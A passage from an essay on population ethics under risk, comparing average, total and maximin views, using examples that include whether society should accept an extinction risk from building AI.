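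Even people who favor average utility have to decide how to calculate the average under uncertainty. McCarthy and colleagues compare three methods. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, one person will exist, with a utility of 0, and if it lands tails, that person and one other will exist, each with a utility of 12.

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected total utility divided by expected population | 8 |
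| Expected value of the average in each outcome | 6 |
| Each person's expected utility if they exist, averaged across people | 9 |

The only rule that satisfies their axioms is to divide the expected total by the expected population. The expected average is more familiar, but Thomas shows that it can rank two options equally when one is much worse for 99 of the 100 people involved. In the first option, 99 people get good lives at 10 if a coin lands heads, and one other person gets a life at −20 if it lands tails. In the second, the 99 people get −20 on heads and the other person gets 10 on tails. The expected average is −5 in both cases.

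In the AI example, the expected average gives a break-even risk of 4.5%, the same as under the total view, because everyone in the failed outcome has 0. Two versions of average utilitarianism therefore give different answers about whether society may run a 20% risk of extinction.

Thomas's version also has a defect. Suppose that if a fair coin lands heads, the first option creates one person at welfare level 10 and the second creates a hundred people at 9. If it lands tails, each option creates one person at 0. The first option has the higher average on heads and the same average on tails, but Thomas's version ranks the second higher, because dividing expected total welfare by expected population gives 5 for the first and about 8.9 for the second.

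This breaks a condition that Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, regard as essential. An option should be better overall if its population is at least as good as the other option's in every outcome, and better in some outcome that might arise. The expected average satisfies this condition, but they object to it for a different reason. Suppose Ann will either certainly live in agony, at a welfare level of −100, or have some chance of not existing. Giving her that chance is obviously better. But if everyone else is even worse off, Ann's life raises the average, so the expected average favours making sure that she suffers. Thomas's version agrees with ordinary average utilitarianism when nothing is uncertain, so it too can count an extra life of suffering as an improvement.

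### Tiny chances of enormous populations

The total view avoids these results. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gives another argument for it by extending Harsanyi's theorem to populations of different sizes without assuming expected utility for individuals or society.

*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* relies on two weak dominance conditions, one across possible events and one across people. *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2022) assumes that if two possible people could have lives of different quality, the better life should go to the one who is more likely to exist. With some basic axioms, this leads to a form of critical-level utilitarianism. In *The Veil of Ignorance Revisited*, Thomas suggests that the most plausible combination of views may support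 a general form of total utilitarianism.

But on the total view, a tiny chance of a vast population can outweigh almost anything. Arrhenius and Stefánsson compare a population that is certain to be very happy with a gamble that will almost certainly produce a miserable one. Suppose we must choose between a billion people at welfare 20 for certain and a gamble with a 99% chance of a billion people at −20 and a 1% chance of a huge population at 1. The gamble has the higher expected total if the huge population has more than about four trillion people, but few people would choose it.

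Under Thomas's principles, we can't avoid this by being cautious about the total, as Pettigrew was when he applied Buchak's rule to total happiness. Thomas shows that anyone who accepts the principles and ranks populations by total utility when nothing is uncertain must rank gambles by expected total utility. A cautious person would have to give up one of the principles or stop ranking risk-free outcomes by their totals.

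Arrhenius and Stefánsson doubt that any theory will be free of such problems. Many people believe that a large enough population is at least as good as a smaller one whose members are only slightly happier. Many small steps like this lead from a very happy population to an enormous one whose lives are barely worth living. That contradicts another common belief, that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of barely good lives. These beliefs are about outcomes that are sure to happen, but the conflict remains when every choice is a gamble. Suppose each population in the sequence arises only if a coin lands heads, and the same population arises on tails in every gamble. The contradiction then follows from the condition that one gamble is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever happens.

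### Maximin and people who may never live

Maximin also needs an answer to the risky existential question, and Thomas notes that different answers produce different versions of the rule.

Suppose non-existence counts as an outcome with a value of 0. Every option leaves some possible people unborn. If society forgoes AI, Leo never exists, and if it builds AI, Maya never exists. As long as no life is worse than non-existence, the worst outcome is 0 whatever society does, so maximin ranks building and forgoing AI equally. It also ranks a 1% risk of extinction equally with a 99% risk. As in the asteroid example, leximin would break the tie in favour of building at any extinction risk below 100%.

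Now suppose a party ignores the possibility of never existing and considers only the lives she might actually have. Each additional generation can then lower the minimum but never raise it. In Parfit's bargain, everyone now alive gets a very long life but nobody has children. Suppose the worst of these lives would be worth 10. If people go on having children instead, and just one of the next 80 billion might have a life worth 9, the minimum falls to 9. Maximin therefore favours ending humanity, even though the person whose life is worth 9 would be glad to be alive.

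Counting non-existence as 0 makes killing everyone harder to justify, because the people killed get 0. But maximin still prefers certain extinction if a longer future might contain even one life worse than nothing, as it did when one person was in constant pain, because 0 is better than a life of agony.

Thomas finds a similar problem with the view that we should only minimise harm. On this view, creating a bad life harms someone, but failing to create a good one harms nobody. Since any child might have a bad life, the view implies that it is always better, other things being equal, not to have children. Maximin has the same implication because only the worst possible life counts, however unlikely it is.

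A follower of Rawls could reply that Rawls used maximin to compare institutions for people who would exist anyway, and never meant it for deciding how many people should live. In that setting, nobody can raise the minimum by preventing the worst-off from being born. Restricting the rule in this way avoids the absurd results, but maximin can then oppose the AI gamble only on behalf of people already alive.
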